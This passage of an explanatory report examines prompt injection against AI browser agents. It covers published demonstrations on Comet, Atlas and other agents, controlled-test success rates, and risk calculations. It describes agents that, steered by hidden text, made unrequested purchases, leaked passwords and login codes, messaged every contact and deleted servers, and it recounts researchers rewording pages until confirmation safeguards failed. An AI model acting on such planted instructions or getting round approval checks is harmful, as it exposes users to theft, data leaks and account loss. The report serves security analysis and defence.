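Bank transfers give the user much less time to undo the harm. FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment service, delivers money within seconds with "instant finality", according to the Cleveland Fed's *An Update on the Federal Reserve’s Instant Payments Service* (2023). Its rules allow banks extra time when they suspect fraud, as PYMNTS's *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud* explains. But a transfer from the customer's usual browser looks less suspicious to the bank than one from an unknown device.

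Stolen money can sometimes be frozen after a transfer. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to recover from errors, classifies completed financial settlements as irreversible, which is too strong a description of the victim's position. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists 3,574 incidents involving domestic transfers in 2025, with losses of about $833 million, of which about $507 million (61%) was frozen. These are frauds that victims reported, and IC3 advises victims to ask the sending bank for a recall as soon as they recognise the fraud. A hijack that looks like normal use delays that request because the victim takes longer to notice it.

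The provider largely decides whether deleted cloud data can be recovered. PocketOS thought that its newest usable backup was three months old, but its cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data. Railway already delayed deletions made on its website by 48 hours, but the coding agent had used the API, the interface for other programs, where deletion took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support site, an employee told another customer that such a deletion was permanent. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. If a browser agent had deleted the data through the website, the delay would already have applied, and the user would have had two days to notice.

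Restoring a backup can erase work people have done since it was made. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file to its state before the agent's edit also erased every later edit by someone else. A company that restores yesterday's database may lose today's bookings.

### Where they do not help

Messages are harder to take back because they affect other people. *Task-State Governance* treats a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Their view fits a hijack better. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but a colleague who has read a private diagnosis will still know it. Some contacts may also open a malicious link before the correction arrives.

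Copied data can't be taken back. The user can change a leaked password or replace a card, which makes the copy less useful, but can't do anything similar for medical letters or private photographs. Requiring approval for purchases and other changes may not prevent the copying. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded attacks on agents that used an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. A rule requiring approval only before the agent changed something would have covered 18. The rule covered the other 11 only when the researchers also treated opening a web page as a possible way to send data out. Maria's agent leaked her address this way, by opening a link.

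A changed password is often a small problem if the user still controls the recovery email, because an ordinary reset restores access. If the attacker also controls that mailbox, the attacker receives the reset link. The user then has to prove ownership of the mailbox through the email provider's staff or automated checks, while the attacker can keep resetting passwords on other accounts. Recovering the account does not undo what the attacker read, sent or bought in the meantime, which needs a separate remedy if one exists.

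## What have researchers made real browser agents do?

Since August 2025, security researchers have made commercial browser agents buy goods, message a user's contacts, open a password vault and delete servers. The researchers usually start with a browser logged in to some accounts, put hostile text where the agent will read it, and give the agent a request that any customer might make. They then publish a video or written account of what the agent did. None of them reports a victim outside the tests.

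### The first attacks on Comet

Perplexity released its Comet browser in July 2025, and researchers had published several attacks on it by October. Futurism's *Agent Grift* describes one of the first, which Brave published in August. The researchers pointed Comet to a public Reddit post containing a hidden prompt. The user had asked only for a summary, but Comet followed the hidden malicious instructions. It looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's open Gmail and posted both in a reply on Reddit. Anyone who saw the reply in time could have used it to log in to the Perplexity account. Comet did all this without a confirmation step, although summarising a page doesn't require posting a public comment.

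Brave later warned that an attacker could steal money from a signed-in bank account in the same way, but it demonstrated only the theft of a login code.

Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, ran a simpler test in the same month. It built a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and asked the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet found the watch, filled in the saved address and card details, and completed the purchase without asking. In others, it stopped or asked the user to finish the checkout.

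Comet missed the fraud, as a hurried shopper might. The shop's pages contained no hidden instructions, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have prevented the purchase. But the researchers sent Comet to the shop themselves. A criminal would first have to get the agent there, perhaps through an advert or a search result.

LayerX's CometJacking, published in October 2025, put the attacker's instructions in the address of a link. When the user clicked the link, Comet treated the instructions as the user's request. It read data from services connected to the agent, such as Gmail and the calendar, and sent it to a server that LayerX controlled. LayerX got past a check that Perplexity had built to stop sensitive data from leaving. The attack required the user to click an unfamiliar link, whereas Brave's attack required only that the user ask for a summary.

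Perplexity has changed Comet since 2025, so these attacks may no longer work as published. Comet still leaked private data in most runs of the later tests by Wang and colleagues, so the underlying weakness seems to have lasted longer.

### A calendar invitation and a password vault

Zenity (2026) announced its PleaseFix attacks on 3 March 2026, starting with two on Comet. In both, an attacker sent the user a calendar invitation and the user asked Comet to deal with it. One attack copied files from the user's computer. The other, which Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes in detail, targeted the password manager 1Password.

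The top of the calendar invitation showed ordinary meeting details. The attacker's instructions were further down in the description, where few people would look but the agent read everything. Comet went to 1Password's website, where the unlocked browser extension signed it in automatically. The agent searched for a stored login, displayed the password, and sent the username and password to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contained them. It then returned to the calendar and reported the task finished.

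In a second version, the agent took over the whole 1Password account. Signing in to 1Password from a new device requires both the account password and a Secret Key, a code generated on the user's device that the company cannot recover. Comet was already signed in. It changed the password, with the extension filling in the old one, and then copied the Secret Key from a recovery document that 1Password offers after a password change. The attacker then had everything needed to sign in from another device, and the user was locked out.

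1Password's Secret Key is designed to keep out strangers on other devices, and it still does, but it gave no protection here because the agent was working inside the user's own session. A second login factor, such as a code from the user's phone, would have stopped the attacker from signing in to the stolen account, but not from stealing individual passwords, because the agent could read those without logging in again.

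The attack also required the user to have the 1Password extension installed and unlocked, and to hand the invitation to Comet. The full takeover worked only if the account had no second factor. Zenity Labs does not estimate how many Comet users meet these conditions, and it took the password from a vault entry it had set up itself. The conditions are plausible, however, because Perplexity and 1Password announced a partnership in September 2025 to bring the extension into Comet, and handling invitations is a typical task for an assistant.

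Both companies have since added protections that could have stopped the attack, but users have to switch most of them on. For example, a user can bar the agent from 1Password's website. The Decoder notes that Perplexity's block on local files, which addresses the other attack, is on by default. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that Zenity got around that block twice, because each version left open another way to reach the same files. A fixed rule in the software, like Perplexity's, is generally stronger than asking the model to refuse, but it still has to cover every route to the files.

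### How Atlas got another agent to place an order

Zenity presented its wider research at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026. One demonstration ended with an Amazon order the user had not requested, for delivery to an address the user had not chosen. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* gives the fullest account.

The user was viewing a thread on the social network X and asked Atlas to do something routine, such as sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. A comment Zenity had posted there led Atlas to a website Zenity had built. Following the instructions on that site, Atlas went to Amazon, where the user was signed in, put a tablet in the basket and replaced the delivery address with the attacker's, and no safeguard stopped it.

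Atlas then stopped at the button that places the order. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to get it to click the button, and failed every time. They concluded that OpenAI had written the limit into the software, so no wording on a web page could change it.

Amazon's website, however, had its own AI shopping assistant, Rufus, which could place an order for whatever was in the basket. The researchers had Atlas open a chat with Rufus and ask it, as if Atlas were the customer, to complete the purchase. Rufus ordered the tablet using the customer's saved card, but its reply described an Xbox that would arrive on Monday.

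Amazon had built Rufus to buy things for customers who asked, and this request came through the customer's chat window in their logged-in session, so Rufus acted on it without being hijacked. Atlas was already a confused deputy, and Rufus became a second one when it used Amazon's ordering system on Atlas's behalf.

OpenAI added a confirmation step so that a person would approve each purchase, and it did not let Atlas click the button to complete a checkout. But Atlas could still type into a chat box, and Amazon let its own agent, Rufus, place an order when a customer asked for one there. Although each rule was sensible for the company's own agent, together they made it possible for Atlas to buy something without a person's approval.

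OpenAI could try to close this gap by making Atlas ask the user before sending any message that amounts to a purchase. Atlas would then have to recognise such messages from their wording, which is much less reliable than blocking a button. It would also have to do this on every shop's website, and each shop's assistant works differently.

Amazon is better placed to add the check, because every purchase on its site goes through its own ordering system. The approval has to reach the person by a route the agent can't use, such as a notification on their phone, because Atlas could answer yes if Rufus asked "Are you sure?" in the chat. This would slow shopping for people who use Rufus themselves, and it would protect only purchases on Amazon.

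Even if Rufus had refused, Atlas would already have changed the delivery address and filled the basket. A user who later approved an order without checking the address might have sent the goods to the attacker. Zenity did not test whether this would happen, which depends on how the shop stores a new address.

OpenAI has since retired Atlas, and Amazon replaced Rufus in May 2026 with an assistant called Alexa for Shopping. Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent* reports that the new assistant looks very similar in practice. Amazon has moved it from a separate chat button into the main search bar, so browser agents will probably come across it more often. Amazon's *Rufus* page now describes the new assistant and lists features such as filling the basket, buying an item automatically once it reaches a set price and updating delivery instructions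 on request. Zenity tested only Rufus, so its work doesn't show whether Alexa for Shopping would accept the same request from an agent.

### Messages to every contact

Zenity's other main attack on Atlas also began with a newsletter, a comment on X and a hostile website. The agent opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, read the contact list and sent every contact a phishing message from the user's account.

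Zenity Labs describes four safeguards that Atlas had against this. One checked whether the page looked malicious, another looked for prompt injection in the text, and a third checked whether the user meant to act on a sensitive site. The fourth was OpenAI's instruction that the model ask the user before sending a message. Each of the first three stopped Atlas at some stage, and Atlas at first also paused to confirm before sending. The researchers then rewrote their page until Atlas continued. By the end, Atlas accepted the attacker's text as the user's approval and didn't ask the user.

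All four relied on a model's judgement, unlike the fixed limit on Amazon's purchase button. Atlas also showed a red ribbon throughout the WhatsApp attack to mark the site as sensitive. The ribbon only warned the user, who could have stopped the agent if they were watching.

WhatsApp also worked as designed. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* points out that nobody breached the service and that its encryption remained intact. Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages in transit, but an agent inside the account can still write new ones.

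The messages could spread the attack much as a computer worm spreads, because they invited the recipients to sign up for the newsletter too. If a recipient asks their own browser agent to deal with the invitation, that agent opens the hostile page, and the attack may start again from the recipient's account.

Whether an attack like this keeps spreading depends on how many new hijacks each hijack causes. Suppose, hypothetically, that each user has 200 contacts, 1% of them hand the invitation to a browser agent, and half of those agents follow the hostile page's instructions. Each hijack then causes 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1 new hijack on average, roughly the point at which the attack can sustain itself. If only 0.1% of contacts hand the invitation to an agent, the average falls to 0.1 and the spread soon dies out.

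The real figures for 2026 are probably closer to the lower scenario, since Gulf News describes adoption of AI browsers as modest. Zenity showed the first step, in which one hijacked agent messaged everyone in the user's address book, but did not show a second user's agent being taken over. Those messages are serious even if no other agent is hijacked, because people are more likely to trust a link from a friend, and a contact without a browser agent can still open it and fall for ordinary phishing.

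### Stolen accounts, deleted servers and false memories

The remaining Black Hat attacks affected other products and other kinds of account. The table summarises three groups of these attacks from Zenity's overview, using the company's names for them.

| Attack | How it starts | What the agents did | Which safeguards failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude-Site Scripting | The user asks Claude in Chrome to summarise an inbox that contains a malicious email | Copied the user's Gmail, shared the whole Google Drive with the attacker, and helped take over Slack, X and Claude accounts | The mode in which Claude asks before acting |
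| Agent127 | Hostile content sends the agent to a program running on the user's own computer | Comet and Gemini in Chrome gave the attacker control of the computer; Copilot in Edge corrupted a database | Blocks in Gemini and Edge; Comet had none |
| HistoryFixing | One click by the user or the agent adds false entries to the browsing history | Gemini deleted live servers on Amazon's cloud service, Copilot leaked the browsing history, and Atlas gave the attacker access to private source code | The agents treated the history as facts about the user |

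The attack on Claude used the extension's ability to run its own scripts inside a page, a capability that had worried Roesner and Kohlbrenner most. According to SecurityWeek, Claude also passed emailed login codes to the attacker in the takeovers of Slack and X.

This worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting, which is more worrying. A script can carry out many operations, but the user may see only one request to run it. Few users could tell from that request what the script would do to their account.

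Agent127 mainly threatens software developers. Their computers often run databases and programming tools that accept commands from the same machine without a password, on the assumption that no outsider can reach them. A browser agent on that machine can open these tools like any other page. Someone who uses a laptop only for email and shopping probably has none of them installed, so the attack would have far fewer targets there.

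HistoryFixing has the longest delay between the attack and the harm. Some agents read the browsing history to learn what the user has been doing, and false entries stay there until the user clears it, so they can influence a task weeks later. By then, the user may have forgotten the page that added them, and the agent's mistake will look unconnected to it.

Like Zenity, LayerX studied more than one product. Its BioShocking research, published in June 2026, covered six. Testing several products makes it harder to blame the results on one careless developer, especially since the five companies in Zenity's work include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

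### Conflicting accounts of the Black Hat results

News reports of Zenity's talk disagree on several points. Gulf News reports more than 20 security issues, while Zenity's overview gives no total and sorts the attacks into six groups across five products. Both can be right, since one group may contain separate problems in several browsers. But the total means little, because Zenity describes PleaseFix as a class of attacks, not a single vulnerability, and there is no obvious way to count the instances of a class. A technique that works on three products could count as one issue or three.

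The reports also name different browsers as the most resistant. Zenity Labs calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser it has tested, and Gulf News repeats that ranking. SC Media, which covered the talk, says that only Chrome with Gemini did well. It reports that the researchers could not get Gemini to interfere with local files and struggled to make it open a malicious address, and that Google was the only company to fix every flaw Zenity reported.

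The two rankings partly measure different things. Zenity Labs praises the limits that OpenAI built into Atlas, such as no access to local files, while SC Media also credits Google for its repairs. Gemini did well only in comparison with the other browsers. Zenity's own overview includes Gemini deleting servers and, through a programming tool, giving an attacker control of the user's computer. Neither account reports a test in which all five browsers faced the same attacks the same number of times, so there is little basis for any ranking.

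Where a news report differs from the original research, the research is the better guide. SC Media writes that Atlas persuaded Rufus to swap a cheap item for an Xbox. According to Zenity Labs, the order was for a tablet, and the Xbox appeared only in Rufus's mistaken reply. SC Media also reports that Atlas made private code repositories public, but according to Zenity's overview, the agent added the attacker to one private repository. This second difference matters to a victim because removing one attacker's access is easier than dealing with code that anyone could have copied.

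Treating the demonstrations as real losses is a more serious mistake. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in its *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) describes the flaws as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property". Zenity refers to victims in its publications, but these are roles in a demonstration. The company does not say whose accounts it used and reports no harm to anyone outside the research. Incident counts based on such summaries would therefore include conference demonstrations as real attacks.

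### How much weight the demonstrations can bear

Most of this research comes from companies that stand to gain from it. Zenity sells security for AI agents and announced $125 million in new investment in the week of the Black Hat talk. One article (Zenity, 2026) covers both the research and the investment, and ends by inviting readers to book a product demonstration. LayerX and Guardio also sell security products, and Brave competes directly with Comet and Atlas.

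These interests probably affect which attacks the companies publish and how alarming the names are. Zenity, for example, uses the term "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to click on anything malicious, but the user still has to give the agent a task that leads it to the hostile content. The term doesn't make clear that a person who never asks Comet to handle invitations is safe from the calendar attack.

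There is less reason to doubt that the attacks took place. Zenity reported that it failed to make Atlas press the purchase button, a detail that a company wanting only to frighten customers could have left out. The developers had a motive to deny the findings, but OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks", and its article on hardening Atlas describes prompt injection as an open challenge for agent security. Perplexity and 1Password changed their products. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who are university researchers, also succeeded in stealing data on Atlas.

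A successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible on a particular version of a product, under conditions the researchers chose. It gives almost no information about how often the attack would work, because a video of one success doesn't show how many attempts the researchers needed. Zenity Labs does not report success rates for its attacks on Atlas or on the 1Password vault. Guardio gives somewhat more information by mentioning runs in which Comet refused, but its account was not designed to produce a rate either.

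Zenity reported the Atlas attacks to OpenAI in January 2026, almost seven months before the talk. OpenAI told reporters that it had since strengthened Atlas and that the same protections now apply to browsing in the newer ChatGPT app, so the attacks may fail there as published.

The work on Atlas also took considerable effort. The researchers built a convincing website, studied each safeguard and revised the page repeatedly, spending days on a purchase button without success. That much work would discourage an attacker targeting one ordinary person. But an attacker who posts a link to the finished page under a popular thread on X could reach many people without repeating the work, at least until the developer changes its safeguards.

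## How often do attacks succeed in controlled tests?

Researchers repeat an attack many times under controlled conditions to measure its success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In tests published in 2026, the rate ranges from 0% to more than 85%. Some of this variation comes from differences between agents, but much of it comes from how researchers set up the tests and count the results.

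### What the percentage counts

Suppose researchers ask an agent to buy printer ink from a product page where they have planted a review containing instructions to change the delivery address. If the agent changes the address in 20 of 100 runs, the attack success rate is 20%, but only for that agent, that task, the attacker's goal and the wording of the planted instructions.

The agent also has to reach the review that contains the attack. If it never gets there, the run counts as a failed attack even though the agent never saw the attack. Anthropic avoids this in its current browser test by using only environments in which the agent always sees the attack.

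The way researchers count attempts can change the reported success rate tenfold. Suppose an attacker tries each of 100 scenarios ten times, succeeding exactly once in 20 of them and never in the other 80. The success rate is 2% per attempt (20 of 1,000) but 20% per scenario (20 of 100). Both figures are correct, and a developer can publish either.

Some tests use a fixed list of known attacks. In others, an adaptive attacker, either a person or a program, sees what the agent did and rewrites the attack. Zenity's researchers did this, revising their page until Atlas sent the WhatsApp messages. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against a fixed list and still fall for a new attack, so a low success rate for an adaptive attacker is stronger evidence that an agent is secure.

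Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. An agent may click a fake login button but stop before typing anything, which would count as a success in one test and a failure in another. Some researchers use a program to check whether the harmful action took place. Others have a language model read the record of the run and judge whether the attack succeeded, which is more flexible but introduces some errors.

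### Hostile reviews in a test shop

*Who Pays the Price?* measured attacks in a working imitation of an online shop. The attacker could only write reviews, set ratings and edit product information, as an ordinary reviewer or seller can. The researchers applied 13 attack templates to each of 12 product categories and ran every case three times on each of four combinations of agent and model, for a total of 1,872 runs. In the study's other 1,296 runs, they tested a much stronger attack for comparison, putting the attacker's text directly into the user's request.

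| Agent | Model | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% |
| Browser Use | GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% |
| Browser Use | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% |

Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attack success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser and by less than one point in Browser Use. So testing a model on its own does not reliably predict how a product built on it will behave.

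The study found that attacks on the user, such as unwanted purchases, altered orders and leaked personal details, succeeded in about half the runs on both agents. They disrupted the user's own task in fewer than one run in five, so the user would often have seen nothing wrong.

Attacks on sellers, such as distorting a product's ratings or cancelling orders, succeeded more often, in 57% to 60% of runs. When a hijacked agent leaves a false rating for a competitor's product, the user may lose nothing and so have little reason to report it, despite being the person best placed to notice. The study also counts harm to the shop's operator, but this mostly reflects the benchmark's design, which labelled every attack on a user or seller as harming the operator too.

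Attacks worked best when their goal resembled what the user wanted. The agents bought the attacker's preferred product in 71% and 79% of runs when it was in the same category as the product the user had asked for, compared with 31% and 28% when it was in a different category. Attacks that stay within the user's task are also the hardest to spot.

The researchers also started Browser Use at different points in the shopping task. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started from the home page and in 97.2% when it started at the hostile text. The records of the runs suggest that the first rate was lower because the agent more often failed before reaching the text, not because it resisted the text better. *Who Pays the Price?* therefore treats its rates as a lower bound for more capable agents. This follows only if those agents are no better at resisting the text once they see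 it, and the developers' figures below suggest that some are better.

When a hostile review's star rating clashed with its wording, the attack's success rate fell from 56% to 19% with GPT-5 but stayed at 86% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the attacker chooses the rating and can easily make it match the wording. In another small experiment, the researchers changed only the picture of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi, adding false promotional claims. The agent then chose that pack in 77% of runs, up from 10%. When the product also had a low rating, the agent chose it in 23% of runs.

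GPT-5 judged whether each attack succeeded, and it agreed with human annotators on about 91% of those decisions. That is accurate enough to support the large differences in the table, but not the gap of less than one point between the two Browser Use results. The study covers one shop and two models from 2025. It tested no defences, so its rates describe agents that had little beyond the model's own judgement to protect them.

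### Fake login pages

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a phishing page could fool an agent into typing a password when the attacker did not know what the user had asked the agent to do.

Researchers copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each, leaving the rest of the page unchanged. Each pop-up had a message presenting login as necessary to continue, a login button and a close button. The login button led to a form that requested sensitive information. The 1,175 tasks came from an existing collection and were ordinary requests, such as finding information or comparing products.

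To write each message, the researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, summarise the page and draft a reason for logging in. Two language models, one of them reminded to distrust suspicious instructions, then predicted whether an agent would click. If either predicted that the agent would not click, the program revised the draft. The researchers therefore adapted the attack to each page but not to the agent they later tested.

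The team ran the Browser Use agent with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agent clicked the fake login button in 93% of tasks and entered sensitive information in 86%. Three different agents running GPT-4o entered sensitive information in 79% of tasks on average, with individual rates ranging from 68% to 89%.

The models differed mostly in what they did after the click. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always filled in the form, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often left it incomplete or returned to the original task. Guo and colleagues suggest that persistence, which is usually useful in an agent, helps the attacker here because a persistent agent also completes the fraudulent form.

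These very high rates apply only once the agent has reached a page that the attacker controls completely, and they don't measure how likely a user's agent is to get there. The researchers also invented the sensitive information and gave it to the agent along with the task. If a developer keeps passwords away from the model, the agent can't type them, but it could still enter an address or phone number that the user mentioned earlier.

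### The developers' own figures

AI companies publish some test results in system cards, which describe the safety tests and limits of a model or product. Anthropic has the longest series of results for browser use, starting with its 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome. It later tested the pilot's original safeguards against an adaptive attacker that tried and combined known techniques, with 100 attempts per environment. With Claude Sonnet 4, 10.7% of attacks succeeded. Improved safeguards cut this to 2.0%, and to 1.4% with the newer Claude Opus 4.5.

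The system card for Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, describes a different test. It has 129 environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers, who are hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The attacker gets ten attempts at each environment, and a program checks whether the attack worked. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, first with no safeguards around the model and then with auto mode. Auto mode checks incoming content for injected instructions and blocks outgoing actions that look dangerous. The following results are for models using extended thinking, which means they reason longer before acting.

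| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

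Without safeguards, Mythos 5 followed the attacker's instructions about 30 times as often as Sonnet 5, even though Mythos 5 is the more capable model. The safeguards removed nearly all of that difference.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* goes too far in suggesting, from the 0% result, that the problem may be solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, zero successes would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an attacker succeeding in up to 2.3% of scenarios. The sample is not random, because attackers can invent attacks that the red-teamers did not try.

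The result also applies only when auto mode is on. Anthropic says that Cowork never runs without safeguards because it always checks incoming content, but the published browser test doesn't include results for that check alone. The protection for a user without auto mode therefore falls between the two sets of figures, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell where in that range.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) reports performance similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model more resistant. However, the system card's summary also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

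OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 0.21% of indirect prompt injection attacks succeeded against Astra in internal tests, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. It gives no separate rate for browsing. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so the success rates are probably lower than they would be against an unfamiliar attacker.

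The same system card reports tests without an attacker, in which the models received deliberately ambiguous instructions in realistic workplace software. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0%, and Astra's was 6.8%. When the models also received OpenAI's rules on when to ask the user for confirmation, as they do by default, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. So even an agent that resisted every injection would sometimes spend money without permission, at least in tests designed to provoke it.

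Google is the hardest developer to assess. The technology news site VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in mid-2026 and found no published prompt injection results for the Gemini 3 models. PromptArmor, a security company, claims successful attacks on models from every leading provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark. The benchmark tests office workflows such as analysing a bond portfolio, so its results are weak evidence about Gemini shopping in Chrome.

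### Why the figures cannot be ranked

These results don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is better at resisting attacks, because each company chose its own tasks, attackers and way of counting. Astra's 0.21% therefore can't be ranked against either Opus 5's 3.70% or Anthropic's 0% with auto mode.

Which model resists attacks better can depend on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in several versions, including Sol, the most capable, and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna in OpenAI's own tests, which makes Luna look slightly safer. But in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which Anthropic reports in its card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol and 43.9% against Luna.

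Updating a benchmark can also change a model's result. OpenAI used a later set of Gray Swan's attacks, with 1,810 attacks instead of 1,130, and reported an attack success rate of 27.0% for Sol within 15 attempts. Astra's rate on that set was 8.5%. Anthropic reported 2.0% for Opus 5 on the smaller set, but Sol's results suggest that the larger set is harder, so the gap between Opus 5 and Astra is uncertain. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

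Gray Swan collected the attacks in a competition in which people attacked several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic notes that Gemini's result is not directly comparable because some of the attacks may have been written to target that model.

Results from different years are also hard to compare when the test changes. Anthropic replaced its test between evaluating Opus 4.5 in 2025 and Opus 4.8 in 2026, so the rise in the attack success rate without safeguards, from 8.0% to 31.5%, doesn't show that its models became easier to hijack. The fall from 31.5% to 3.70% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is meaningful because both models faced the same 129 environments.

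Results from other kinds of work don't carry over to browsers. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding test, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. Publishing only the coding result would have badly misled customers.

### From one attack to a year of browsing

A low rate per attack can still produce a large total. Let *p* be the chance that one attack succeeds and *n* the number of attacks. The agent resists one attack with probability 1 − *p*. If the attacks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, the agent resists all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one hijack is therefore:

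1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, an agent facing 100 attacks has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of resisting them all and a 63% chance of being hijacked at least once. A 1% rate is realistic for a well-defended product of 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* cites it as Anthropic's attack success rate against an adaptive attacker and describes it as a meaningful, unsolved risk.

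Most users will not encounter 100 attacks soon, so the calculation must also include how often they encounter one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one page in 10,000 contains an attack, an agent reads 50 pages a day for its user, and each attack succeeds 1% of the time.

1. The agent reads 50 × 365 = 18,250 pages in a year.
2. The chance that a given page is hostile and that its attack succeeds is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million.
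3. The chance of at least one hijack in the year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^18,250, or about 1.8%.

Among a million such users, about 18,000 would suffer a hijack in a year. An individual user might reasonably accept a 1.8% risk, but the developer, shops and banks would have to deal with all 18,000 cases.

| Success per attack (*p*) | At least one hijack in 10 attacks | At least one hijack in 100 attacks | Yearly chance per user, with the invented exposure | Users hijacked among a million |
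| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% | 16.7% | about 167,000 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 1.8% | about 18,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.18% | about 1,800 |

When the success rate *p* is low, cutting it tenfold cuts the number of victims almost tenfold. So a developer's improvement from 10% to 1% is worth having, even though it leaves thousands of people exposed.

### What happens when attacks are not independent

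The formula assumes that every attack has the same chance of success and that attempts do not affect one another, but real results do not fit these assumptions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high.

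The reason is probably that the 4.7% is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose half the scenarios have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half can't be broken. The average is 1%. If every scenario had that 1% chance, an attacker would break into about 63% of them within 100 attempts. Here the attacker breaks into only 43%, because more attempts don't help with the unbreakable half.

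In Anthropic's browser tests, successful attacks clustered in a small share of scenarios. If each attempt against Opus 5 without safeguards had an independent 3.70% chance of success, ten attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 41 of the 129 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in only 11. Guo and colleagues' results show the same pattern. They made nine attempts on each of 80 pages. Even at a success rate of 68% per attempt, independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded at least once on every page, but with two of the three agents, all nine attempts failed on a few pages.

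Clustering lowers the chance of at least one hijack for someone who meets many different attacks. It does not change the average number of hijacks across all users, which is the number of attacks they meet multiplied by the average success rate. In the invented example, that average is about 18,000 a year whether or not the attacks are independent. But if most people use the same few models, there may be very few hijacks for months and then a great many when someone finds wording that works.

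An adaptive attacker can also exploit the clustering by practising against the same system, discarding the attacks that fail and publishing only those that work. In the 11 scenarios where at least one attack on Opus 5 succeeded, about 43% of attempts succeeded. With the invented exposure, a 3.7% success rate gives each user a yearly risk of about 6.5%. If every hostile page carried an attack that works 43% of the time, the risk would be about 54%. That higher figure is close to a worst case, because it leaves out Anthropic's safeguards and assumes that nobody blocks the attack all year.

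Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life because outside attackers don't know exactly what they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt. This argument is more convincing for a company's private system than for a consumer browser agent. Anyone can install a consumer agent and practice attacks on it, as Zenity did with Atlas, although the developer may notice.

The estimate for a million users depends just as heavily on how common hostile pages are. If one page in a million contained an attack, instead of one in 10,000, the original calculation would give about 180 hijacked users a year. The frequency of hostile pages has to be measured on the web because laboratory tests can't determine it.

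## Are such attacks already happening outside the laboratory?

People have put instructions for AI agents on thousands of live web pages, and at least one browser agent in everyday use has read many of them. However, a limited search of news coverage up to early October 2026 found no confirmed case of a user losing money, data or an account because someone hijacked their browser agent.

Reports often run together four separate events. Suppose a seller hides text in a product listing that tells agents to buy a gift card and send the code to the seller:

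1. The text appears on a live page, where anyone who scans the web can find it.
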